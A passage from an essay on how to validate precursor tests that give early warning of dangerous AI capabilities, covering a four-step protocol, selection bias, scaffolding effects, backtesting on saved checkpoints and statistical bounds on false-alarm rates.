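1. Choose one precursor test, the score that counts as an alarm, and a horizon, such as 12 months or a fourfold increase in computing power.
2. Define the target capability by a separate measurement, such as a trial with human users or a complete simulated attack.
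3. List the series of models to follow, including small and specialised ones that will probably never gain the capability.
4. Run the precursor test on every series now. At the end of the horizon, measure the target capability in every series, and publish both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

The unit of analysis is a series of models because a single finished model doesn't develop further. An alarm for one model in the series is a prediction that the same model or a successor will have the target capability before the horizon ends.

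Measuring the target capability in every series is expensive, so evaluators will want to check only those that set off the alarm, much as OpenAI's rules allow. That is a sensible use of money, but any low-scoring model that has the capability will go unnoticed, and the detection rate will seem to be 100 percent. Testing a random sample of the low-scoring models would be enough to estimate how many the alarm misses.

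The rules also have to specify the instructions and tools each model gets. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice of agent alone changed the score on SWE-bench Verified by almost 30 points, enough to move a model across most thresholds. The alarm score should be well below the maximum, and the evaluators should name in advance a harder test to use when models approach that maximum. They should also keep the questions private, because a developer that trained for the precursor test could raise its score without getting closer to the target capability. Epoch AI notes that many companies work specifically on their SWE-bench scores.

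Precursor tests are in one respect easier to check in AI than in ecology, because a developer can save copies of a model throughout its training and run a new test on them years later, while nobody can go back and take more samples from a lake before it tipped. Snell and colleagues relied on such copies. Researchers can also repeat the training of small models with one thing changed, as Howe did. A new test on old copies is still a backtest, so evaluators should choose the precursor using some families of models and measure its error rates on others.

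Few model families exist, however, and they resemble one another because developers use similar data and methods. Suppose a precursor raises no false alarms in 20 models that lack the target capability. If the models are independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the 20 models come from eight families, as Ruan and colleagues' new models did, and members of a family behave alike, the rate could be as high as 31 percent.

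If a company restricts a model after an alarm and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the restriction may have worked. Ecologists face the same problem when a manager acts on a warning. A lack of attacks is weak evidence about what a model can do, especially when its developer limits who can use it and how. Sceptics of Mythos relied partly on such evidence when they pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to test it in a secure setting with the safeguards switched off, as Hong and colleagues did with harmless stand-in tasks. If a company stops training after an alarm, even that test can't show whether the capability would have appeared, and the study should count the case as unresolved.
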